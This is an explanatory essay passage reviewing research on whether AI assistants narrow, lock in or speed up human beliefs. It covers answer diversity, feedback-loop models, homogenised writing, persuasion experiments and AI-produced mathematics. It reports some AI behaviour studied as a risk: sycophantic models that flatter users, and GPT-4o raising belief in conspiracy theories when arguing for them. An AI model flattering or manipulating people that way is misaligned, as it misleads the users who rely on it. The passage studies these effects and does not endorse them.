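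The effective number of claims generally rose over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score, an average of 2,621 per topic. But the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19% more, and no model reached that level. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts GPT-5 at 18.7% less varied than Google, but the study's figures work out at about 16% less.)

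Retrieval helped a good deal, adding about 660 to an average score of 940. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the most common claims more reliably. The models also drew more on English sources than local ones. Wright and colleagues checked eight countries. For five of them, answers to English questions matched the English Wikipedia better than the Wikipedia in the country's own language, and the reverse was true for none.

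These scores measure the variety within each model's answers, so we can't tell from them whether a second assistant would tell a person anything new. They also cover 200 requests on each topic, while most people make one, though few people read 40 web pages either. More claims may not mean more viewpoints, and some of the claims may be false. Still, the rise is evidence against a steady narrowing of AI answers, and developers can increase variety by giving models better sources to search.

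### Where models do disagree

Models differ more clearly on politics. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures, then had each model judge whether its own description was favourable. Because they didn't ask for political opinions directly, a model trained to decline such questions would still reveal its leanings. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Western models also differed among themselves, for instance on figures associated with inclusion or social inequality.

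Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and American models supports the same conclusion, since the Chinese models refused far more questions about Chinese politics. So competition does give people some choice of viewpoint, at least where developers or their governments have different aims. People who use only American assistants will see only some of these viewpoints.

Models with different political leanings can still make the same errors, though. Two assistants could disagree about a president and still repeat the same outdated medical advice, because nobody at either company had a reason to check it. Competition seems most likely to produce variety on questions people already argue about. It probably produces less variety on assumptions that nobody disputes yet, such as the belief in 1985 that acid caused ulcers.

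### Variety inside one assistant

Model pluralism means that AI systems with different viewpoints and evidence are available and that people use them. A related idea is to build the variety into a single model. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

An Overton pluralist model puts all the reasonable views into one answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whichever viewpoint the user requests, so it could discuss eating meat as a Jain or a cattle farmer would. A distributionally pluralist model gives each answer about as often as people in some population would. If 10% of them think eating meat is wrong, the model would give that answer about 10% of the time.

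None of these is obviously good for a new moral view. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and in 1738 few people would have included Benjamin Lay's. Steering only helps users who already know which view to ask for. A model that matches today's proportions would present today's majority view most often. Since each user normally sees one answer, most would never see the minority view.

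Early evidence from Sorensen and colleagues suggested that post-training makes models less distributionally pluralist. Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett offered a more hopeful explanation in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). They found that post-trained models often combine in one longer answer what an untuned model would spread over several, so the answers look more alike but each contains more. This helps users, who usually read only one answer. But in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 Americans on whether models' answers represented their views, and found that the answers covered, on average, fewer than half of the distinct viewpoints.

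Steering models also has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its metaphors much more varied in wording and imagery. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. In the earlier study of American climate opinions, models also didn't match the real population well.

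### Would more models prevent a collapse?

AI-written text ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models, which can gradually degrade those models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models slows this down. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. For each later round, they pooled and shuffled the text the copies had written, then divided it among them as training data. After each round, they measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

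A single model trained on everything did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen models started badly because each had so little text, but then improved. When the models were larger, sixteen did best over the ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text narrowed the gaps but hardly changed the best number of models.

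This supports pluralism only indirectly. The models were thousands of times smaller than current ones, and they differed only in which random pieces of Wikipedia they were trained on. Hodel and West measured prediction, so their results don't show whether a minority opinion would survive. Part of the benefit may also have come from each copy training on less of the bad text, though Hodel and West don't think this explains all of it.

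Extra models also can't supply evidence that is missing from everyone's data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove a version of this in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a lender's model tends to misjudge, and the training data cover 1,000 randomly chosen people. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, every model trained on the data may wrongly reject the group's members, and training more models won't help. With data on 4,600 people, the chance falls to 1%. Additional models do help when the errors come from random choices during training, because another run can produce a different result.

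The same presumably applies to moral movements. If the web contains almost nothing written by people in a despised group, ten companies that train their models on the web will probably all leave out that group's case. A company that recorded interviews with them, or licensed their newsletters, might widen the range of viewpoints more than another ten models trained on the web.

### Would people choose variety?

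People could get more variety today by asking two assistants, or by asking one for the best case against its own answer, but there's little direct evidence on how many do. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people researching a disputed topic with a conversational AI searched more one-sidedly than people using ordinary web search. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports that people rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

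If companies offered assistants with openly different values, many people would probably pick one they already agreed with, as newspaper readers often do. Suppose half the people in a country use an assistant that treats eating meat as wrong, and the other half use one that treats it as fine. The effective number of viewpoints would be two instead of one, but a century could pass without anybody changing their mind, which would leave each half in its own soft lock-in.

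That might still be better than a single view for everyone. People dissatisfied with one side would have an alternative, and each side would preserve arguments the other might need later. But in most of the cases where variety has helped people correct errors, the groups also exchanged ideas. Mokyr's European scholars wrote to one another across borders, and Hodel and West's models trained on one another's text. Zollman's isolated scientists did better only if their disagreement eventually ended. The vegan's and the farmer's assistants would allow a similar exchange only if each sometimes gave its user the other side's best argument, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many users would like an assistant less for doing so.

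## Is AI use already narrowing or fixing what people believe?

As AI assistants spread through a country, people's essays about eating meat might become more alike. More people might come to think that eating meat is fine, and they might keep thinking so even after seeing good evidence against it. Only the last of these three changes is lock-in, though people often discuss them as if they were one. Essays can become more alike while opinions stay the same, and opinions that shift can shift back. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that more uniform text isn't a problem in itself.

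### A loop that counts evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues think a feedback loop between AI and its users could produce lock-in. In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, the AI and each user take a new measurement with some random error. The users tell the AI what they now believe and how confident they are, and the AI combines their reports and gives everyone the result.

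The user and the AI each treat the other's view as new evidence. A user tells the AI that the number is about 7, gets the same answer back, and becomes more confident, even though the answer was partly based on the user's own report.

Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of a belief's variance, so four equally good independent measurements justify four times the confidence of one. The AI multiplies the confidence of each user's report by a trust weight, *λ*₁, and adds up the results. Each user multiplies the confidence of the AI's answer by another weight, *λ*₂. A trip from the users to the AI and back therefore multiplies their confidence by

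(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades, new measurements come to determine what people believe, and beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from new measurements grows only steadily, so new evidence eventually hardly changes anyone's beliefs.

In an example with one AI and 100 users, Qiu and colleagues say that lock-in only requires both weights to be above 0.1. When both are exactly 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 and beliefs still converge on the truth, but at 0.11 the product is 1.21 and they don't. So people could lock themselves in even while giving the AI's answer about a ninth of its stated confidence.

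Lock-in is this easy only if the AI becomes more confident as it gains users. With a weight of 0.1 on each user, the AI adds up 100 discounted reports and ends up about ten times as confident as any one user. If it only averaged its users' beliefs and confidence, its weight on each user would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the product would be *λ*₂. However many users there were, lock-in would then require them to trust the AI more than themselves (*λ*₂ > 1).

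Real assistants probably do something closer to averaging, since an assistant with a billion users doesn't express a thousand times the confidence of one with a million. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence someone less than five friends do. But many people trust an AI more than themselves on subjects they know little about, and this is often sensible. The model also leaves out what the AI learns from sources other than its users, and that information could break the loop.

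### What exactly gets locked in

The paper's main theorem seems to contain a misprint. As printed, users' private estimates never reach the truth when the loop is strong enough. But a private estimate is the average of a user's own measurements, which always converges on the right number, regardless of the AI. The proof in the appendix is about the combined estimate, which includes what the AI reported.

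Qiu and colleagues' model describes something closer to soft lock-in than to the irreversible lock-in they define. Everyone in the locked-in population still has the right answer in their own measurements but gives it almost no weight. If they trusted the AI less for long enough, the recycled confidence would shrink and their measurements would outweigh it. The appendix extends the result to changing trust, but only if trust stays high enough throughout.

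The theorem also proves only that the locked-in belief isn't exactly right, not how far off it is. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, the final belief is a weighted average of all the measurements. Each round counts about 9% less than the one before, so the fiftieth counts only about 1% as much as the first. But 100 people took part in the early rounds and their random errors mostly cancel out, so the error in the final belief is typically only about 3% of the error in a single measurement.

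Few people would mind locking in an error that small. The loop would be much more dangerous if everybody's early evidence were wrong in the same way, as happened when a poor stain hid the bacteria that cause ulcers. Better evidence would arrive too late to have much effect. The model leaves out this case, which matters most, because it assumes that errors are independent.

### Simulated users and real conversations

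Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop by having a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and an authority they consulted. They used four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority chose whichever of the group's beliefs best matched its own view, and the simulated people then updated theirs. Another model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

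The instructions probably caused some of this. They described the authority as an expert, barred the simulated people from calling the question complex, and required them to take an unambiguous stance. A group following those rules is unlikely to settle in the middle. The group also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that beliefs converged but doesn't test whether they would resist correction.

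The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract concepts from these conversations and software to arrange 5.4 million of the concepts in a tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. "Veganism" and "animal rights" might share a small branch, while "veganism" and "border dispute" might share only the trunk.

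If the loop is real, users' concepts should become less diverse when a new model version, trained on newer human text, replaces the old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, and the decline lasted. Over the year as a whole, though, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

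Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check that the drops didn't just reflect a change in who was using the site. All six combinations of measures and filters they ran pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure wasn't (p = 0.07).

Three version changes is a small sample, and a new version can change what people use a chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence early-stage. Even if the loop caused them, the data show what people wrote to a chatbot, not what they believed. Someone who used to ask about abortion and tariffs but now asks only about tariffs may not have changed their mind about either.

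### Retraining on beliefs that AI has shaped

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop, with more attention to who supplies the training data. Each person starts with one piece of information. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of people they know and the AI's answer, while the AI trains on everybody's current beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing, and the researchers measure how far the shared belief is from the average of the original information.

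Suppose three quarters of the population belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority, and people mostly listen to their own group. Even without AI, the majority can have up to 90% of the influence on the belief the population eventually agrees on, because minority members hear from the majority much more than the reverse. If both groups rely on the AI equally and its training gives the majority more than 90% of the weight, the AI always makes that belief worse. In general, the threshold is *π*²/(*π*² + 1), where *π* is the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority.

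Giving the minority extra weight helps when the groups are moderately separate, but it can overcorrect when they mix freely and backfire when they hardly talk to each other.

The paper's main result is that some choices of training weights improve the agreed belief across a wide range of conditions if the AI retrains slowly, but practically none do if it retrains quickly. An AI that retrains quickly mostly relearns beliefs that it has just influenced. Frequent retraining, the usual remedy for outdated answers, therefore brings in new findings sooner but also strengthens the feedback between the AI's answers and people's beliefs. We can't use the model to determine which effect is larger, because nobody in it learns anything new after the start.

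### Knowledge collapse

Rare knowledge could also disappear without any such loop, because AI makes common knowledge easier to get. Peterson (2024) calls this "knowledge collapse" and models it in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. People in his model choose between sampling from everything there is to know and using an AI that takes less effort but offers mostly the middle of the range. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples.

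Suppose 1% of ordinary sources mention a useful but obscure fact, and the AI never does. If all 100 samples come from ordinary sources, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the fact. If 90 of them come from the AI, the chance falls to about 10%. Each generation decides what is worth looking for based on what the previous one kept, so the narrowing grows over generations.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations it was 0.09 when AI offered no discount, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when AI was 50% cheaper. But he assumed that AI leaves out the extremes and that the truth includes them, so the simulation can only show how fast knowledge would shrink under those assumptions. Real assistants may be moving the other way, since Wright and colleagues found that most model families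 had become more varied. People in Peterson's model can prevent this loss if they know that rare knowledge is valuable enough to pay for.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different danger, that people stop learning because AI gives them such good advice. Someone deciding how to invest needs to know about shares and bonds in general and about their own circumstances. They usually learn some of both while working out what suits them, and a little of the general knowledge reaches other people. If an AI recommends a particular investment, they have much less reason to make that effort.

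A person who stops learning loses little, because the general knowledge they would have added would mostly have helped others. But general knowledge has to be renewed as the world changes. In the model, if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut back their learning sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. The advice is then useless too, because people no longer understand enough to apply it. A more accurate AI can therefore leave everyone worse off. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the research centre that published the paper, describes the best policy in the model as a temporary ban on such AI followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy.

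Hardly any government would deliberately make AI advice worse, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the remedy politically infeasible. It also objects that nobody has measured how much people reduce their learning when AI improves, although the model's predicted collapse depends on this. Its criticism that the model doesn't allow for AI producing general knowledge is weaker, because Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also analyse a version in which AI does. In that version, some general knowledge survives but can still decline.

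There is some evidence for the first step. According to the same critique, public knowledge sharing fell by 25% on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Much of what disappeared may have been routine questions that the site had already answered. If people have also stopped writing up rare bugs, the loss is more serious, because other programmers and later AI models learn about those bugs from the write-ups.

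### Text has become more alike

The evidence that AI makes writing more uniform is fairly strong. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research on language, viewpoints and reasoning. It also argues for a position, and it later appeared in a journal as an opinion paper, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*.

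Its best examples are experiments in which people wrote with AI. When Indian participants used AI to write about subjects such as food, their essays were more like those of Americans and referred less to local rituals and symbols. In another study, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas and described them in more detail than people working without it, but their ideas were less varied.

Stylistic variety has also fallen on Reddit and in scientific writing. But both now include text that AI wrote or edited, so the writing can become more uniform even if nobody's thinking has changed. Similarly, an Indian participant who accepts a suggested sentence about pizza may still prefer biryani. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't followed people over time to see whether relying on AI changes how they reason without it.

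### Opinions shift, at least briefly

Experiments show that writing with AI can change opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant set up to favour one side of a debate about social media. The participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found much the same in two experiments with about 2,600 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect.

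Both teams deliberately biased the assistant and measured opinions soon afterwards. Ordinary assistants are usually less biased. For example, in the experiment with GPT-4o's summaries of historical events, the default summaries moved opinion only slightly, if at all.

The best evidence on persistence comes from a different situation, in which an AI openly argued for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate study of charitable giving, the AI's influence on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

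Even a small effect is notable when it lasts ten months after a single conversation. But most people who had changed their minds must have drifted back at least partway, which is not what we would expect from lock-in.

### No study has shown that opinions resist correction

Williams-Ceci and colleagues' result about warnings comes closest to showing resistance to correction. Even after learning that the assistant was biased, people kept the opinion it had nudged them towards. But learning that a source is biased is different from seeing evidence that the opinion is wrong, and someone can reasonably decide that a biased assistant made a good point.

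Outside the laboratory, Spiro's study of forecasters found no clear sign that they had absorbed AI models' errors, though the test was too weak to rule it out. Follow-up studies are possible, since *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which tested whether AI can correct people's misconceptions, surveyed 326 participants again after two months. A study of lock-in would have to give people an assistant that favors one side of an issue for some months, then show them good evidence for the other side and see whether they changed their minds less readily than people who hadn't used it.

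Repetition could make a large difference in such a study. Participants in the persuasion experiments had only one conversation. Somebody who asks the same assistant about food, health and animals every week would keep getting answers that lean the same way, so the effect might never have time to fade. Repeated answers could keep an opinion in place for years without making it any harder to change once the answers changed.

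## Could AI speed up moral and scientific change instead?

In 1940 two Boston doctors, Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, reported spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined after surgery. Palmer's large 1954 study found no such bacteria and ended most interest in the subject. From 1958 a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics anyway, but a leading American journal rejected his paper and the Greek authorities fined him. With a good AI assistant, a researcher in 1970 could have found the 1940 paper in minutes and asked whether Palmer had used the right stain.

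AI could speed up moral and scientific change in five ways. It makes it easier to find neglected evidence and recheck old claims. It now produces research results of its own. It can argue for hours with someone who holds a false belief without getting tired or rude. It gives dissenters who have no money some of the help that a statistician, an editor and a lawyer would provide. And if it speeds up technology, people will face moral questions that existing customs don't answer. If two or three of these effects are large, corrections should reach people sooner than before AI.

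### Lost papers and old proofs

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in print. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but it is good evidence for the first argument, because an AI found published answers that an expert had missed in his own field.

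AI can also recheck old proofs. Mathematicians do this in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument, but translating a proof into Lean used to be slow and require experts. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November the company said this now took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A startup called Axiom Math then translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Axiom reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

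The theorem held up, so mathematicians now have better grounds for something they already believed. Other sciences have nothing like Lean. No program can tell whether a diet prevents strokes from the logic of the papers alone, and a new trial still takes years. An assistant in 1970 that found both stomach papers might well have sided with Palmer, whose study was much larger.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

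On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims at least some success on roughly 9% of them. It claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

One of the manuscripts gives a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the result implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, still unproved, would reduce this to roughly *x*^(1/2). The manuscript's proof has been checked in Lean, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

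Only 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, so mathematicians have to check more than 200 in some other way. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were notable, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

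People still have to check that a Lean proof establishes the statement they care about, because the computer only checks that it establishes the statement in the code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid motion, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

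OpenAI chose which results to publish, so a list that somebody else drew up in advance is a useful check. In August 2026 Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems for a benchmark, requiring that a solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models $300 to spend on each problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By 29 October, less than three months after Bloom chose the problems, people or AI systems had solved 17, a quarter of the list, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This makes it hard to deny that AI has sped up this kind of mathematics.

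### Solving a problem and replacing a framework

Mathematicians agree on what would count as solving an Erdős problem, because they accept the definitions and know what a proof would look like. Alfred Wegener had no such agreed test for continental drift, because geologists disagreed about how much matching fossils counted for without a known mechanism for moving continents. The historian Thomas Kuhn drew a similar distinction in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), between solving puzzles within a framework and replacing the framework that defines the puzzles.

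Most of the AI results seem to be of the first kind. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI announced ten more results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read them told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This suggests that the AI results extend current mathematics instead of replacing it. It isn't a reason to dismiss them, because human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas.

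The closest example of a reversed consensus is OpenAI's claim in late October to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, concerns puzzles in which yes-or-no variables must satisfy a set of conditions. It implies that, in the worst case, the time any algorithm needs to solve these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers use it. Two of the people who developed it are helping to check the disproof, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Verge.

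If the disproof holds up, it will answer one common worry about lock-in, that models can only repeat the beliefs in their training data. The model presumably trained on a great deal of text that treated the hypothesis as true, and it still found an argument against it. A model searching for a proof succeeds if its argument passes the checker, however unpopular the conclusion. But the disproof wouldn't change the framework, because everybody already agreed on what the hypothesis meant and what would refute it.

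The distinction isn't sharp. In the early nineteenth century, mathematicians working on an old question about Euclid's parallel lines ended up with new kinds of geometry. Solving enough problems could make some of today's frameworks look wrong or pointless, but people would first need time to understand the solutions. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't follow the AI's paper on one of his favourite problems.

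Evidence from laboratory science is thinner. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found a new enzyme system in the genes of viruses. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, narrowed these to the 20 most interesting, and noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one of them. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside experts called the finding early and incremental, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

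Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. If Anthropic is right, the agents independently rediscovered in a day what a specialist group had kept unpublished for years, which would still be a large speed-up. If Mestre's fear is right, the example mostly shows how a model can pass on work people have already done.

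### More papers on fewer topics

AI could speed up each scientist's work and still narrow what scientists study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its results agreed well with human experts' judgments. It identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

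Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. Some of this advantage must exist because ambitious or well-funded scientists adopt new tools first. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

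To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how wide an area batches of AI papers and batches of other papers covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, which makes sense, since a neural network is little use with only a dozen observations.

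The 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, although people often describe it as AI shrinking science. Adding a narrow batch of papers to a wide one can't make the wide one narrower. Science as a whole shrinks only if AI draws researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied. The career rewards make that plausible, but the figure doesn't measure it. Most of the AI in the sample was older machine learning, and the researchers call their results for chatbots and similar systems preliminary.

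Another finding may matter more for lock-in. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. In Zollman's model, scientists can benefit from hearing less from one another because they keep different ideas alive. But the scientists in this study seem isolated from one another while still working on much the same topics.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It links AI use to more citations and to greater novelty, both in what papers study and in how they combine existing knowledge, though the results depend heavily on how researchers use AI. The two studies are compatible because a hundred papers can each be new in some way and still all address the same popular problem.

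### Expert help for dissenters

An AI assistant could have helped Barry Marshall in 1984 with his statistics, grant applications and replies to critics, but everybody else could have had the same help. When AI makes polished papers easy to produce, journal editors can no longer treat polish as a sign of effort. They may rely more on the author's reputation, which would hurt an unknown doctor from Perth. Mathematicians read OpenAI's manuscripts because OpenAI had sent them. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

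In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes the view that using AI to speed up research is like adding lanes to a road when a tollbooth is causing the delay. In mathematics, Lean removes part of the delay, because an unknown amateur with a formal proof doesn't need anyone's trust. Marshall, by contrast, needed patients, a year of follow-up and colleagues willing to believe his results.

Dissenters may also become more secretive. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He says researchers may therefore stop sharing promising directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). A minority idea would then reach fewer people who might test or improve it.

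### Arguing people out of false beliefs

The best evidence that AI can correct people's beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the first large experiment in 2024. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against those reasons, while the control group discussed something unrelated. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down by the same amount two months later. Most of that group still leaned towards their theory after the conversation, but about a quarter no longer did. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

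Later experiments explain why this works. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that the AI was a human expert. The conversations worked about as well as when people knew they were talking to an AI, and also reduced other unfounded beliefs. In another follow-up, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they told the AI to persuade people without facts and evidence. These results are encouraging because they suggest that people still respond to evidence.

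But the same method can spread false beliefs. In experiments released in 2026, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without its safety training raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did much the same. People rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. A second conversation could reverse the increase in belief, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So truth has an advantage when the AI has to be accurate, but that requirement is up to the developer or whoever writes the instructions.

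AI persuasion is also a problem when the experts are wrong. Costello and his colleagues had an AI argue against beliefs that are almost certainly false. In 1985, an AI that argued for the expert view equally well would have talked some people out of the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

### AI in moral argument

Fact-checkers can't score moral arguments in the same way, so researchers have tested whether AI can help people discuss their disagreements. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a statement by combining the predicted rankings as if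 they were votes. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included dissenters' points but kept the majority's position. This is useful for a council that has to make a decision soon, but a moral minority might prefer the division to continue. If Benjamin Lay and his fellow Quakers had used the machine in 1738, it might have produced a statement that regretted the cruelty of slavery and asked owners to be kind, rather than one that called for abolition.

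Since then, people have used AI in larger deliberations, though the evidence from them is weaker. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast about a million votes on one another's ideas for the city's future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. Residents agreed on far more than many people expected, but the exercise had no comparison group, and residents didn't have to defend their opinions. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. No trial seems to have tested whether AI-aided deliberation helps a group recognise a moral error that nearly all its members share.

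Some philosophers think AI could help speed up moral change. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. It would gather the relevant facts and work out which action best fits a person's own principles, without the tiredness and bias that affect human judgement. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers preferred an assistant that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves people to reach their own conclusions. For example, it might ask someone who says that causing needless pain is wrong, and who would never hurt a dog, why pigs are different. Many moral reformers have argued this way, and an AI could do it with everyone who was willing.

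Robert Sparrow doubts that machines can do much of this. He argued in 2021 that moral advice carries weight partly because of the character and experience of the person giving it, and that a machine has neither. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor objects that AI reflects patterns in what people have already said and done, whereas moral progress requires imagining something better. She also worries that people who hand over moral judgement to AI will lose the skill.

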